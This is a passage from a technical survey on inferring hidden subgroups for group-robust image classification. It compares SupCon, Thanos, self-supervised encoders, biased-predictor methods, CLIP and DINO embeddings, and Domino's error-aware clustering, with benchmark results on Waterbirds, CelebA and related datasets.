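The encoder trained without labels beat SupCon on all five datasets. Its lead was by far the largest on CIFAR-10, where the coarse labels only separated animals from vehicles. Chen and colleagues argue that collapse is easier with fewer coarse classes, which would make it a risk on most hidden-group benchmarks, since they have only two. But the lead was only three points on MNIST, which also has two.

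Even SupCon's 51.8% on CIFAR-10 is well short of full collapse. A classifier that knew only whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle would score 20%, because it could get only one fine class right in each of those two groups. The linear classifiers also learned from fine labels, which a clustering algorithm doesn't have, so their scores are an optimistic guide to what clustering would find.

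### Thanos, a hybrid

Thanos is not a self-supervised encoder, although its results often serve as evidence for the self-supervised side. It keeps the SupCon loss and adds a second term that compares an image only with others of its own class:

$$L_{\text{cNCE}}(x_i)=-\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(a(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{x^+\in P_i}e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is an altered copy of the image. The term pulls an image towards its copy and pushes it away from the rest of its class, which counteracts the collapse. A weight α balances the two terms. On CIFAR-10, low values of α left the classes collapsed, and high values spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere. Clusters that matched subclasses appeared only in a small range of values in between.

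Spreading a class out can still leave similar images far apart. If a network is flexible enough, swapping the positions of a blond man and a blond woman, along with their altered copies, leaves the loss unchanged, so the men could be scattered at random among the women. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this in two ways. The first is augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that produces the altered copies, which helps because copies of two similar photographs are themselves similar. Removing it lowered accuracy by 35.4 points. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. The vector has to retain details of the image whether or not they relate to the label, and Thanos appends it to the contrastive embedding. The autoencoder is trained with labels too, through an added classification loss.

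Chen and colleagues then ran the GEORGE pipeline on the embeddings and scored the clusters with F1, which combines precision and recall. The worst-group columns give accuracy, except for ISIC, where they give the area under the ROC curve times 100.

| Method | F1, Waterbirds | F1, ISIC | F1, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, ISIC | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
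| GEORGE | 56.3 | 74.0 | 24.2 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 55.0 |
| SupCon | 47.1 | 92.5 | 19.4 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 66.1 |
| Thanos | 59.0 | 93.8 | 24.8 | 88.6 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | – | – | – | 90.7 | 92.3 | 88.9 |

The CelebA result is the most striking and the hardest to attribute to better clusters. Thanos improved worst-group accuracy by 34 points over GEORGE, but its F1 score was only 0.6 points higher. SupCon recovered the groups less well than GEORGE and still had higher worst-group accuracy. Something else in the training must account for most of these gains. Chen and colleagues note that recovery and robustness did not always go together, and leave the question open.

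On average, Thanos recovered groups 7.7 points better than GEORGE, but nearly all of that gain came from ISIC. On that dataset, SupCon, a loss that should erase differences within a class, did almost as well as Thanos. The encoder evidently still represented ISIC's coloured patches after supervised training. The comparison leaves out InfoNCE alone, so it supports adding within-class information to a supervised encoder but gives no direct evidence about clustering embeddings from an encoder trained without labels.

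### Structure that survives collapse

Ordinary classifiers trained for long enough also tend to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point, a pattern known as neural collapse. But k-means run within a class returns the same clusters if all distances in that class shrink by the same factor. A class that looks like a point next to the other classes may therefore still split cleanly at a smaller scale.

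Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its representations had collapsed by standard measures. They projected each merged class into two dimensions with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, is designed to keep neighbours together, and split it in two with k-means. A linear classifier trained on the ten cluster labels was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels. The two halves of a merged class were still visibly separate after 1,000 epochs.

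Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's finding goes further than the accuracy-gap argument for GEORGE, because the hidden classes separated even when the network was equally accurate on both. But the conditions made clustering easier. Each hidden class made up half of its merged class, the number of clusters was known, and the classes merged, such as airplanes and dogs, had little in common. When they trained on the official CIFAR-100 superclasses, which group similar things, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles. The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight penalty.

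Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found that a network can learn subclasses and then lose them. They trained a ResNet-18 with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, and checked at intervals how well a linear classifier could tell the 100 subclasses apart. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% for some subclasses, and then fell, while superclass accuracy never dropped.

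In their mathematical analysis of a linear model, many different weights minimise the supervised contrastive loss. Some of these keep the subclasses distinct on new data, but the solution with the smallest weights does not. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent causes the forgetting because it tends towards simple solutions.

In both studies, the structure of the images emerges before the labels dominate the representation. The amount of structure that lasts differs between the studies, which could be due to either the different losses or the greater similarity of the CIFAR-100 subclasses. Both studies support clustering a task-trained network's embeddings early in training, which may avoid the collapse without a second encoder.

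### What self-supervised training suppresses

An encoder trained without labels still has to discard some features. Xue and colleagues study this "feature suppression" in a model where each image is a sum of independent features plus noise, and the embedding has p dimensions. They rank the features by how much they vary across the dataset, and include a constant term with the value 1 in the ranking. The simplest solution keeps the p largest entries and drops the rest.

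Suppose pose has a variance of 0.9, backdrop 0.7, gender 0.4 and hair colour 0.3. A three-dimensional embedding keeps pose, backdrop and the constant, so it contains nothing about gender. A fourth dimension adds gender, and a fifth adds hair colour.

The theorem is about the feature that defines the class, but the loss uses no labels, so the ranking works the same way for a hidden attribute. The theorem also suggests that rare groups have two disadvantages. An attribute with a small minority adds little variance, so it may drop out of the embedding, and even if it remains, k-means may miss the group. This point about rare groups is an extrapolation, since Xue and colleagues assume that all combinations of features are equally common.

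The neural network experiments used images with random bits added as an extra channel. The bits make an image easy to identify but are unrelated to its content. On CIFAR-10 with two such bits, accuracy on the ten original classes rose from 34.4% with a network 4 units wide to 72.0% with 64 units and 76.7% with 128. Widening the network also enlarged the embedding, but a wider network is more capable in other ways too, so embedding size may not explain the whole gain. With 15 random bits on MNIST, a larger embedding did not cure the suppression.

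Some feature suppression is harmless or even useful for group inference. Xue and colleagues count it as a failure when an easy, irrelevant feature such as the background displaces the class, but someone clustering within each class already knows the class and wants the embedding to capture the background. Suppression does harm when the easy feature is a third attribute, such as pose, that displaces the attribute behind the classifier's errors.

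The choice of augmentations matters as much as the size of the embedding. Training rewards an encoder for ignoring what the augmentations change and using what they preserve. In the coloured-digit benchmark, most 3s are red and the hidden group is the green ones. If the augmentations shift hues at random, the encoder is trained to give a red 3 and a green version of the same 3 the same embedding. The actual green 3s are then mixed in with the red ones, and no clustering method can separate them. Without hue shifts, the encoder can keep the colours but may represent them at the expense of the digits. Xue and colleagues prove that when augmentations disturb the class feature and preserve enough irrelevant ones, the simplest solution drops the class feature, however large the embedding is.

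In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) normally used augmentations that changed saturation and hue and sometimes removed colour altogether. For the CelebA hair-colour task, they varied only brightness and contrast, because colour was what they had to classify. This adjustment depended on knowing the task, so nobody can make it for an attribute that is still unknown.

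### What the features contain in practice

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, measured which attributes common augmentations preserve. They trained classifiers to tell two groups apart and tested them on augmented images, where a high error meant the augmentations had blurred the difference. They did this for pairs of groups with the same spurious attribute but different classes, and for pairs with the same class but different attributes. They then repeated the measurement on embeddings from SimSiam, a self-supervised encoder trained from scratch on each dataset. MetaShift, which the other benchmarks above do not include, contains photographs of objects in varying contexts.

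| Dataset | Error between classes, images | Error between attributes, images | Error between classes, embeddings | Error between attributes, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 44.9% | 9.4% |

The augmentations blurred the class more than the spurious attribute on every dataset. This makes sense on Waterbirds, because a random crop can easily miss the bird but will nearly always contain some background. Likewise, in the SimSiam embeddings, images of two kinds of bird on the same background were almost indistinguishable, with an error of 44.9% where guessing between equal groups would give 50%, while images of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds were easy to tell apart.

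Hamidieh and colleagues regard this as a defect, and it is one for classification. Even a linear classifier trained on the embeddings with group-balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of only 48.3% on Waterbirds and 77.5% on CelebA. But group inference needs to separate examples of one class that have different values of the attribute, and the last column of the table describes that split. By that measure the encoder is promising on Waterbirds and coloured digits, and much less so on CelebA and MetaShift. However, these results come from supervised classifiers. Hamidieh and colleagues neither clustered the features nor used them to infer groups, and k-means may still miss an attribute that a trained classifier can read from an embedding.

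Their remedy, LateTVG, made the encoder better for the task but slightly worse for finding groups. It prunes weights in the encoder's later layers when processing one of the two views, so that the encoder relies less on the easy features those layers hold. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48.3% to 56.3%, but it also raised the error in telling backgrounds apart within a class from 9.4% to 13.5%.

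Self-supervised encoders also seem to have an advantage over task-trained ones when groups are balanced. Hamidieh and colleagues rebalanced the groups in three ways before self-supervised training, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed by between −0.3 and +3.0 points. In their theoretical example, the groups are equal in size and the classifier still relies on the spurious attribute. A self-supervised encoder can apparently represent the background because the augmentations preserve it, whether or not it predicts the label. Task training should do little to amplify an attribute that is equally common in both classes.

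### Biased predictors in place of clusters

The best-known debiasing methods built on self-supervised features train a simple classifier on those features instead of clustering them, and treat the classifier's mistakes as a sign of the hidden group.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, call their version uLA. They train an encoder without labels on the task's own images, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier to the class labels. Because this classifier is so limited, they expect it to depend on the easiest cue, and they use its prediction ŷ as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. They then train the final network h, starting from the encoder's weights, with an adjusted score for each class y:

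$$p(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(h(x)_y+\eta\log \hat p(y\mid \hat y)\big)$$

Here $\hat p(y\mid\hat y)$ is how often label y occurs in the training data when the biased classifier predicts ŷ, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 90% of the images that the biased classifier predicts are blond really are blond. With η = 1, training adds log 0.9, or −0.1, to the blond score for such an image and log 0.1, or −2.3, to the non-blond score. To get the remaining 10% right, the network has to find strong evidence in the image that the biased classifier missed. The adjustment is not used at test time.

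Tsirigotis and colleagues also use pairs of true and predicted labels as groups in the validation set, so neither training nor the choice of settings requires group labels. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.5%, compared with 47.2% for ERM and 88.9% for GroupDRO with the true groups. On Waterbirds it was 86.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for GroupDRO, but for that dataset they used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of an encoder trained on the task's images. The self-supervised starting weights could have contributed to the CelebA gain, but ordinary fine-tuning from them was little better than training from scratch, so most of the gain probably comes from the adjustment.

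They also made one of the few direct comparisons between a self-supervised and a supervised source of pseudo-groups. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, they trained many networks with different settings and measured the correlation between accuracy on the inferred groups and accuracy on the true ones. It was 0.82 when the biased classifier used self-supervised features and 0.69 when it came from supervised training, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77). The explanation is that a linear classifier on frozen features memorises the exceptions less easily than a supervised network does, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of task-trained features.

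The choice of self-supervised method made a sizeable difference. On the same dataset, with 1% of the training images breaking the correlation, accuracy averaged over groups was 62.5% with MoCo v2+, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins, compared with 25.8% for ERM.

Kim and colleagues weight training images using a committee of classifiers instead of a single biased classifier. They train a ResNet-18 with BYOL on the target images, freeze it, and train small classifiers on top of it (40 for CelebA), each on its own random subset of the data. If a fraction c of the committee classifies an image correctly, that image gets the weight 1/(c + 0.02), which is about 1 when all the classifiers are right and 50 when all are wrong. The main classifier trains on the weighted images, and the committee in turn learns from the main classifier's outputs.

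The ablation on CelebA separates the encoder's contribution from that of the weighting. Ordinary training on the BYOL features gave 38.5% worst-group accuracy. Weights from a single biased classifier raised it to 64.1%, using a committee raised it to 81.3%, and adding the exchange with the main classifier raised it to 85.5%. Kim and colleagues describe the features as rich and free of bias, but 38.5% is below the 47.2% they list for an ordinary ResNet-50. That comparison is between backbones of different sizes, though, and the BYOL features did better than ERM on a different set of CelebA measures. Either way, the features encode gender in a form that a simple classifier can exploit.

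*Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022) describes a way to make the encoder itself biased, by training it without labels under a penalty that limits how many independent directions its features can use. Stronger penalties made the features more biased, which fits Xue and colleagues' result that a small embedding keeps only the easiest features. The biased encoder then helps to pick out the images that break the correlation.

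These methods are evidence that self-supervised features contain the spurious attribute, but only indirect evidence that clustering would find it. A classifier trained on the labels tends to use attributes that predict them. K-means does not use the labels, so it may split the same features by pose instead. However, clustering could find a hidden group whose attribute is unrelated to the label, which a biased classifier would not help identify.

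### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The encoders in these experiments were mostly trained on the benchmark's own images, fewer than 5,000 in the case of Waterbirds. A practitioner today would more likely download DINOv2 or DINOv3, which were trained on far larger collections. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that the original DINO trains a student and a teacher network on different views of the same image.

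Few studies have directly tested DINOv2 or DINOv3 clusters as hidden groups, and none reports worst-group results that can be compared with those for GEORGE or uLA. In the closest recent work, *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) clusters training images to find which ones influenced an image generator's output. Similarity in DINOv2's embedding space predicted that influence better than similarity in CLIP's, even when the clusters were defined using CLIP. The paper suggests that DINOv2 captures more geometric and lower-level features, while CLIP's training on text favours meaning. If so, DINOv2 might be the better choice for groups that differ in background or texture, and have less of an advantage for groups that differ in what a caption would mention, but nobody appears to have tested this on hidden groups.

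DINOv3's progress may not carry over to clustering images into hidden groups. One of its main innovations, Gram anchoring, preserves the relationships between the features of different patches within an image. Siméoni and colleagues test those patch features on tasks such as segmentation, depth estimation and tracking. Clustering usually uses one vector for the whole image, and better patch features don't necessarily make that vector separate blond men from blond women.

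Some new methods use CLIP even though they could use a DINO encoder. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes a method that clusters each class using CLIP features, although it needs only a general-purpose image encoder.

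## The case for large pretrained image and image-text models

A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images can usually separate images of men from images of women, and lakes from forests, without training on a hair-colour or bird task. Supporters of clustering its embeddings argue that broad pretraining gives a separate direction to each attribute people have a name for, so the hidden groups are already separated. The embedding also does not depend on the classifier under study, so the clusters stay the same even if that classifier has collapsed its classes or memorised its exceptions.

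### What BiT and CLIP learn from

BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of large ResNets that Google researchers trained to predict object labels. They released versions trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories and versions trained on about 14 million images in about 21,000 categories. Distinguishing that many categories requires a wide range of visual features. But a label names only the main object, so training rewards BiT for representing a background or a person's gender only when that helps identify the object.

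OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned images. The loss falls when an image's embedding is more similar to the embedding of its own caption than to those of the other captions in a large batch. If one caption mentions a man with blond hair and another a woman with blond hair, hair colour is not enough to match them, so the image encoder has to represent gender too. The exact angle of a head helps much less, because captions seldom mention it. Eyuboglu and colleagues used such embeddings in Domino, their slice discovery method, because they expected distances between them to reflect differences people describe in words, which should make the clusters coherent and easy to name.

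Much of CLIP's advantage over task-trained features could come from the breadth of its pretraining data rather than from captions. In Domino's tests on natural images, CLIP beat BiT when the classifiers' errors were simulated, but not when the classifiers were real. Captions also mention many things besides gender, such as hats, beaches and microphones, so clusters can form around those instead.

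### Naming a cluster in words

Because CLIP places phrases and images in the same space, it can describe a cluster as well as help to find one. Eyuboglu and colleagues first average the embeddings of the cluster's members, weighting each image by how strongly it belongs. They then subtract the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, and look for the phrase t whose text embedding $z_t$ has the largest dot product with the difference:

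$$\hat t=\arg\max_{t}\; z_t\cdot\left(\bar z_{\text{cluster}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for blond hair, maleness and an outdoor setting. The blond class averages (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), and one of its clusters averages (0.8, 0.6, 0.3). If we use the cluster average alone, "blond hair" scores 0.8, "a man" 0.6 and "outdoors" 0.3, so the top description only repeats the class label. Subtracting the class average from the cluster average leaves (0, 0.5, 0), so "a man" scores highest.

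In tests on natural images, Domino named each slice by choosing from thousands of phrases. Its first choice was the true name or a synonym for 35% of rare subclasses, 41% of slices caused by a correlation and 39% of slices with unreliable labels. The name was among the top ten phrases for 57%, 55% and 49% respectively. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes how Domino audited a ResNet-18 that often failed to recognise cars. The descriptions suggested that the model struggled with photos taken inside cars and photos of racing cars.

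The formula returns a phrase even when the cluster has no common theme, so an auditor still has to look at the images. Its only inputs are a list of the cluster's members and their CLIP embeddings, so an auditor could cluster the classifier's own features and use CLIP only to describe the clusters. The ability to name clusters is therefore a reason to use CLIP, but not necessarily to cluster its embeddings.

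### How far apart the groups lie

In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) provide evidence that CLIP separates groups within a class. They tested zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task. CLIP embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and assigns each image to the class with the most similar phrase. The table shows the accuracy of a CLIP ResNet-50.

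| Dataset | What distinguishes groups within a class | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2% | 36.6% |
| CelebA | Gender | 81.9% | 74.0% |
| Living-17 | Species, such as gibbons and gorillas among apes | 86.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Which of two collections the image came from | 69.9% | 39.1% |

CLIP never trained on the benchmarks' training sets, so it cannot have learned these failures from them. If most images of a class lie close to the phrase that names it and one group does not, that group must lie elsewhere in the embedding space. Zhang and Ré checked this by measuring the similarity between images of the same class but different groups. Across several CLIP architectures, lower similarity was associated with lower worst-group accuracy.

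The same separation can hurt zero-shot accuracy and help clustering. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding represents the bird and the second the background. A waterbird is at (0.5, 1) over water and at (0.5, −1) over land, and the first coordinate for landbirds is −0.5. Captions about waterbirds often mention water, so the embedding of the phrase "waterbird" points along (1, 0.6) and that of "landbird" points the opposite way. Against the "waterbird" phrase, a waterbird over water scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. One over land scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so CLIP labels it a landbird. The two kinds of waterbird differ only in background, which puts them 2 units apart, and clustering within the class should find this split.

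In real embeddings, the background accounts for a much smaller share of the distance between images. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and an added object correlate with the type of car. Two images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630 in CLIP's space. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. They emphasise that changing the spurious attribute, here the background, lowers the similarity nearly as much as changing the class.

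Clustering depends more on how variation from the background compares with all other variation. The squared distance between two embeddings of length one is 2(1 − cosine similarity), which gives 0.740 for images that share a background and 0.822 for images that do not. The background adds 0.082, or a tenth of the total. K-means may still group images by background if the other nine tenths are spread over many directions, but not if a single attribute such as viewpoint contributes more to the distance than background does.

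In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether k-means finds the attribute in practice. They reduced the embeddings with UMAP, clustered them, and scored how often the clusters correctly identified the image's background or the person's gender. They compared this with splitting each class by a trained classifier's errors and with naming the attribute in a zero-shot prompt, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". The table gives each method's accuracy on the group it labelled worst. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the spurious attribute.

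| CLIP model and dataset | K-means | Classifier errors | Named prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 57.1% | 5.4% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 95.5% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, MetaShift | 16.8% | 37.2% | 84.9% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 17.9% | 16.1% | 72.0% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.4% | 16.5% | 97.1% |
| ViT-L/14, MetaShift | 13.3% | 40.3% | 85.3% |

On CelebA with the ResNet-50, k-means recovered gender almost as well as a prompt that named it, which fits the thesis. On MetaShift, k-means put most of the worst group in the wrong cluster, although a prompt showed that the same embeddings represented the setting. This could happen if k-means separated the images by animal instead of by setting. Clustering also worked less well with the larger ViT-L/14 than with the ResNet-50 on all three datasets. CLIP seems to represent these attributes along their own directions,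 but k-means often splits the images along a different direction.

### Removing the class from the embedding

If the class dominates an embedding, taking it out should make other attributes more prominent. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, do this with CLIP's text encoder:

1. Embed the name of each class, and stack the text embeddings as the rows of a matrix Z.
2. Compute the projection $\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$. Multiplying an image embedding x by Π removes everything that lies along the class names.
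3. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from Πx, with a correction for unequal class sizes.
4. Divide each class into the images this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and use the two parts as groups.

In the bird example, the direction to remove is (1, 0.6). Removing it leaves each image with only its position along the perpendicular direction, which is 0.60 for waterbirds over water, −1.11 for waterbirds over land, 1.11 for landbirds over water and −0.60 for landbirds over land. A classifier can no longer use the first coordinate to separate the birds. If 95% of birds in the data have their usual background, its best rule is to call everything above zero a waterbird, which misclassifies every bird in the two rare groups and no others.

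Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If γ is the weight on the spurious feature before the projection, the weight afterwards is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s\cdot r_o}{r_s\cdot r_s}$$

Here $r_o$ is the part of the removed class signal that the remaining features cannot reproduce, and $r_s$ is the corresponding part of the spurious feature. If the two are positively correlated, as waterbirds and water are, the spurious feature partly replaces the removed signal in predicting the class.

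On the Waterbirds training set, with a CLIP ResNet-50, this method flagged about 100 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4% recall, 44.3% precision). Using the errors of an ordinary classifier gave similar recall (78.6%) but only 24.1% precision, and using CLIP's zero-shot errors gave 46.4% recall and 15.6% precision.

The final classifier learns to predict the inferred groups, with a correction for their unequal sizes, then sums the weights of the groups in each class. The ablation measures how much each part adds to worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50.

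| Training on frozen CLIP embeddings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Projection, no correction for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Correction, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds comes from correcting for group size, and the projection adds less than three points. On CelebA, the projection adds 21 points, and using true group labels would add almost nothing more. With the larger ViT-L/14, the full method reached 87.2% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 94.8% on MetaShift.

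These results still depend on group labels in the validation set, because Zhu and colleagues used those labels to choose among saved models. The exception is BAR, a dataset of actions such as climbing and diving, which has no validation set. They used the last saved model there and reached 76.8% with the ResNet-50, compared with 54.9% for an ordinary linear classifier and 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP.

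Like the biased predictors built on self-supervised features, Project-Probe-Aggregate does not use clustering, so it supports clustering only indirectly. If we clustered within each class, the projection would remove only the variation that remains in that class along the directions of the class names, and it would probably change k-means clusters less than it changes a classifier's errors.

### One embedding for many models

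With a pretrained encoder, a team doesn't have to train a first network just to get features. The team can embed its images once, store the vectors and reuse them for other tasks on the same images. In their ResNet-50 experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained 4,096 weights, compared with about 25.6 million in the network itself. If the same clusters are used for every model, an auditor can also check whether a new version of a classifier still fails where the old one did.

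Domino also works on models behind an API, because it needs only predictions from the model. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) drops the class labels from Domino's clustering step, so that a hospital, for example, can search for subgroups in unlabelled images after deployment.

Frozen embeddings also help when data are scarce. Zhang and Ré trained a small adapter network on CLIP's embeddings to bring images that CLIP misclassified closer to correctly classified images of the same class. With only 100 Waterbirds training images, one of them from the smallest group, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 42.6 points higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained with a leading robustness method.

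Using a pretrained encoder saves work only if a suitable one exists. Public encoders are available for photographs, X-rays and protein sequences, but Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own for recordings of brain activity, using the accompanying clinical reports. Without such paired text, training on the task may be less work for a specialist.

### Asking for the attribute by name

With an image-text model, researchers can name the relevant attribute in a prompt instead of relying on k-means to find it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) introduced an early version of this approach. It uses CLIP to estimate the probability that an image belongs to each named group, then trains with a variant of GroupDRO that uses those probabilities.

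Jiang and colleagues kept both CLIP encoders frozen and reweighted training using labels inferred from prompts that named the attribute. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 86.5% on Waterbirds, 88.4% on CelebA and 93.8% on MetaShift. They also adapted the clustering method of Seo and colleagues to the same setting, where it reached 67.7%, 86.5% and 89.4%. The two methods weight groups differently, so better labels may not explain the whole gap. More importantly, the prompts require someone to name the attribute in advance, so the groups are unlabelled but already known.

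Several methods therefore try to find the names automatically. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes Bias-to-Text, which captions the images a classifier gets wrong and extracts keywords from the captions. It ranks each keyword by how much more closely CLIP matches it to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. CLIP then sorts the training images into groups using the chosen keywords, and GroupDRO trains on those groups.

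*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) reports that groups inferred from caption keywords gave 87.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 88.4% for true gender labels and 47.0% for ERM. Marani and colleagues raised the 87.8% to 91.0% by captioning images in which they had masked everything except the regions that most influenced the classifier. The keyword search may be less reliable outside the usual benchmarks. *Clarify* (2024) reports pitfalls in applying it to ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations.

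In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) retrieve captions that fit the correctly classified images of a class better than the misclassified ones, then ask a large language model, GPT-4o, which attributes the classifier might depend on. They then label each image by its similarity to sentences about each proposed attribute. They argue that clusters in CLIP's space often mix unrelated attributes. Their method had higher precision-at-10 than Domino, with the largest gains on medical images, but it needs a collection of captions or reports that mention the relevant attribute.

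A language model given only the class names has less information to work with. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model in this way to find attributes, then removes them from CLIP's embedding. Mertia and colleagues measured 3.2% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with this method and 17.7% when they supplied the correct attributes, so part of the problem was that the language model had proposed the wrong ones. It could infer from general knowledge that a type of car often appears in a certain setting, but not which objects the dataset's makers had pasted in.

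Recent work also makes the embedding depend on the request. *CIM-Embed* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model that receives an instruction along with each product's photograph and description. Two cups can have similar vectors when the instruction is to group by material and distant ones when it is to group by colour. On 449 grouping tasks, the model's clusters scored 95.0 on V-measure, where 100 means an exact match with the true groups. The best general-purpose embedding scored 53.1. These tasks tested product grouping, not classifier robustness, but the lower score is further evidence that a general embedding does not necessarily separate items mainly by attributes people can name.

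Candidate spurious attributes can also come from the images themselves. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* describes a method that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to split each image into concepts, then searches those concepts for spurious labels. This could in principle capture attributes that nobody thought to put in a prompt.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

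The main objection is that large pretrained models have biases too. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from web captions may reflect social biases, both in the slices found with them and in the words used to describe those slices, and that underrepresented groups may be less likely to surface. Larger models do not reliably fix this. In Zhang and Ré's tests, zero-shot worst-group accuracy was lower for ViT-L/14 than for ResNet-50 on both Waterbirds (25.7% against 36.6%) and CelebA (62.1% against 74.0%). *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion.

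A biased embedding may still contain the information a fair classifier needs. Zhang and Ré's adapter raised worst-group accuracy to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA without changing the underlying CLIP ResNet-50. Sensitivity to the background is even useful for group inference.

Other researchers try to correct the embedding. In a comparison by Mertia and colleagues, *PRISM*'s projection raised CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 87.6% on a face dataset with one shortcut. On UrbanCars, which has two, even the version with the correct attributes did worse than the 38.7% reached by a linear classifier on the original embeddings. Mertia and colleagues attribute this to the two shortcuts' directions overlapping in CLIP's space, so that removing one leaves part of the other.

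Their own correction, which can be applied without specifying the bias, starts by selecting pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared the background, the added object or both, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. They then learn a linear map that pushes such pairs apart and pulls distant images of the same class together, which raised worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 81.2%. This works for classification, but pulling a class together can merge its hidden groups, so anyone inferring groups should probably cluster before applying the map. The same applies to removing the spurious attribute with a projection.

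Researchers can also audit the pretrained model before relying on it. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents an automated method that uses captions and language models to find a vision-language model's unexpected associations without labelled subgroups. Such an audit can reveal associations the model has learned, but it cannot add an attribute that the embedding lacks. Zhang and Ré acknowledge that the embedding can lack needed information when the task's images differ greatly from the pretraining data, in which case further training may be necessary.

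## The case for combining the task model with an external embedding

Clustering CLIP embeddings can produce a coherent group, such as people in hats, that the classifier already handles well. If the classifier's outputs are clustered instead, a cluster of low scores may mix blond men with badly lit or mislabelled photographs. Supporters of combining the two argue that the external embedding makes clusters coherent and the classifier's behaviour makes them relevant.

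The simplest combination appends the classifier's loss on each image to the image's embedding and clusters the longer vector. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed the groups where the classifier failed, probably because hundreds of embedding dimensions outweigh a single loss value. Their method, Domino, gives the classifier's behaviour a separately weighted term.

### Domino's error-aware mixture model

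Domino describes each cluster by its size, a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, and two sets of proportions, one for the true labels of its members and one for the classifier's predictions. It looks for the clusters that make the validation data most likely:

$$\max\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ stands for membership in cluster j, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of example i. The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Fitting alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters to fit their members.

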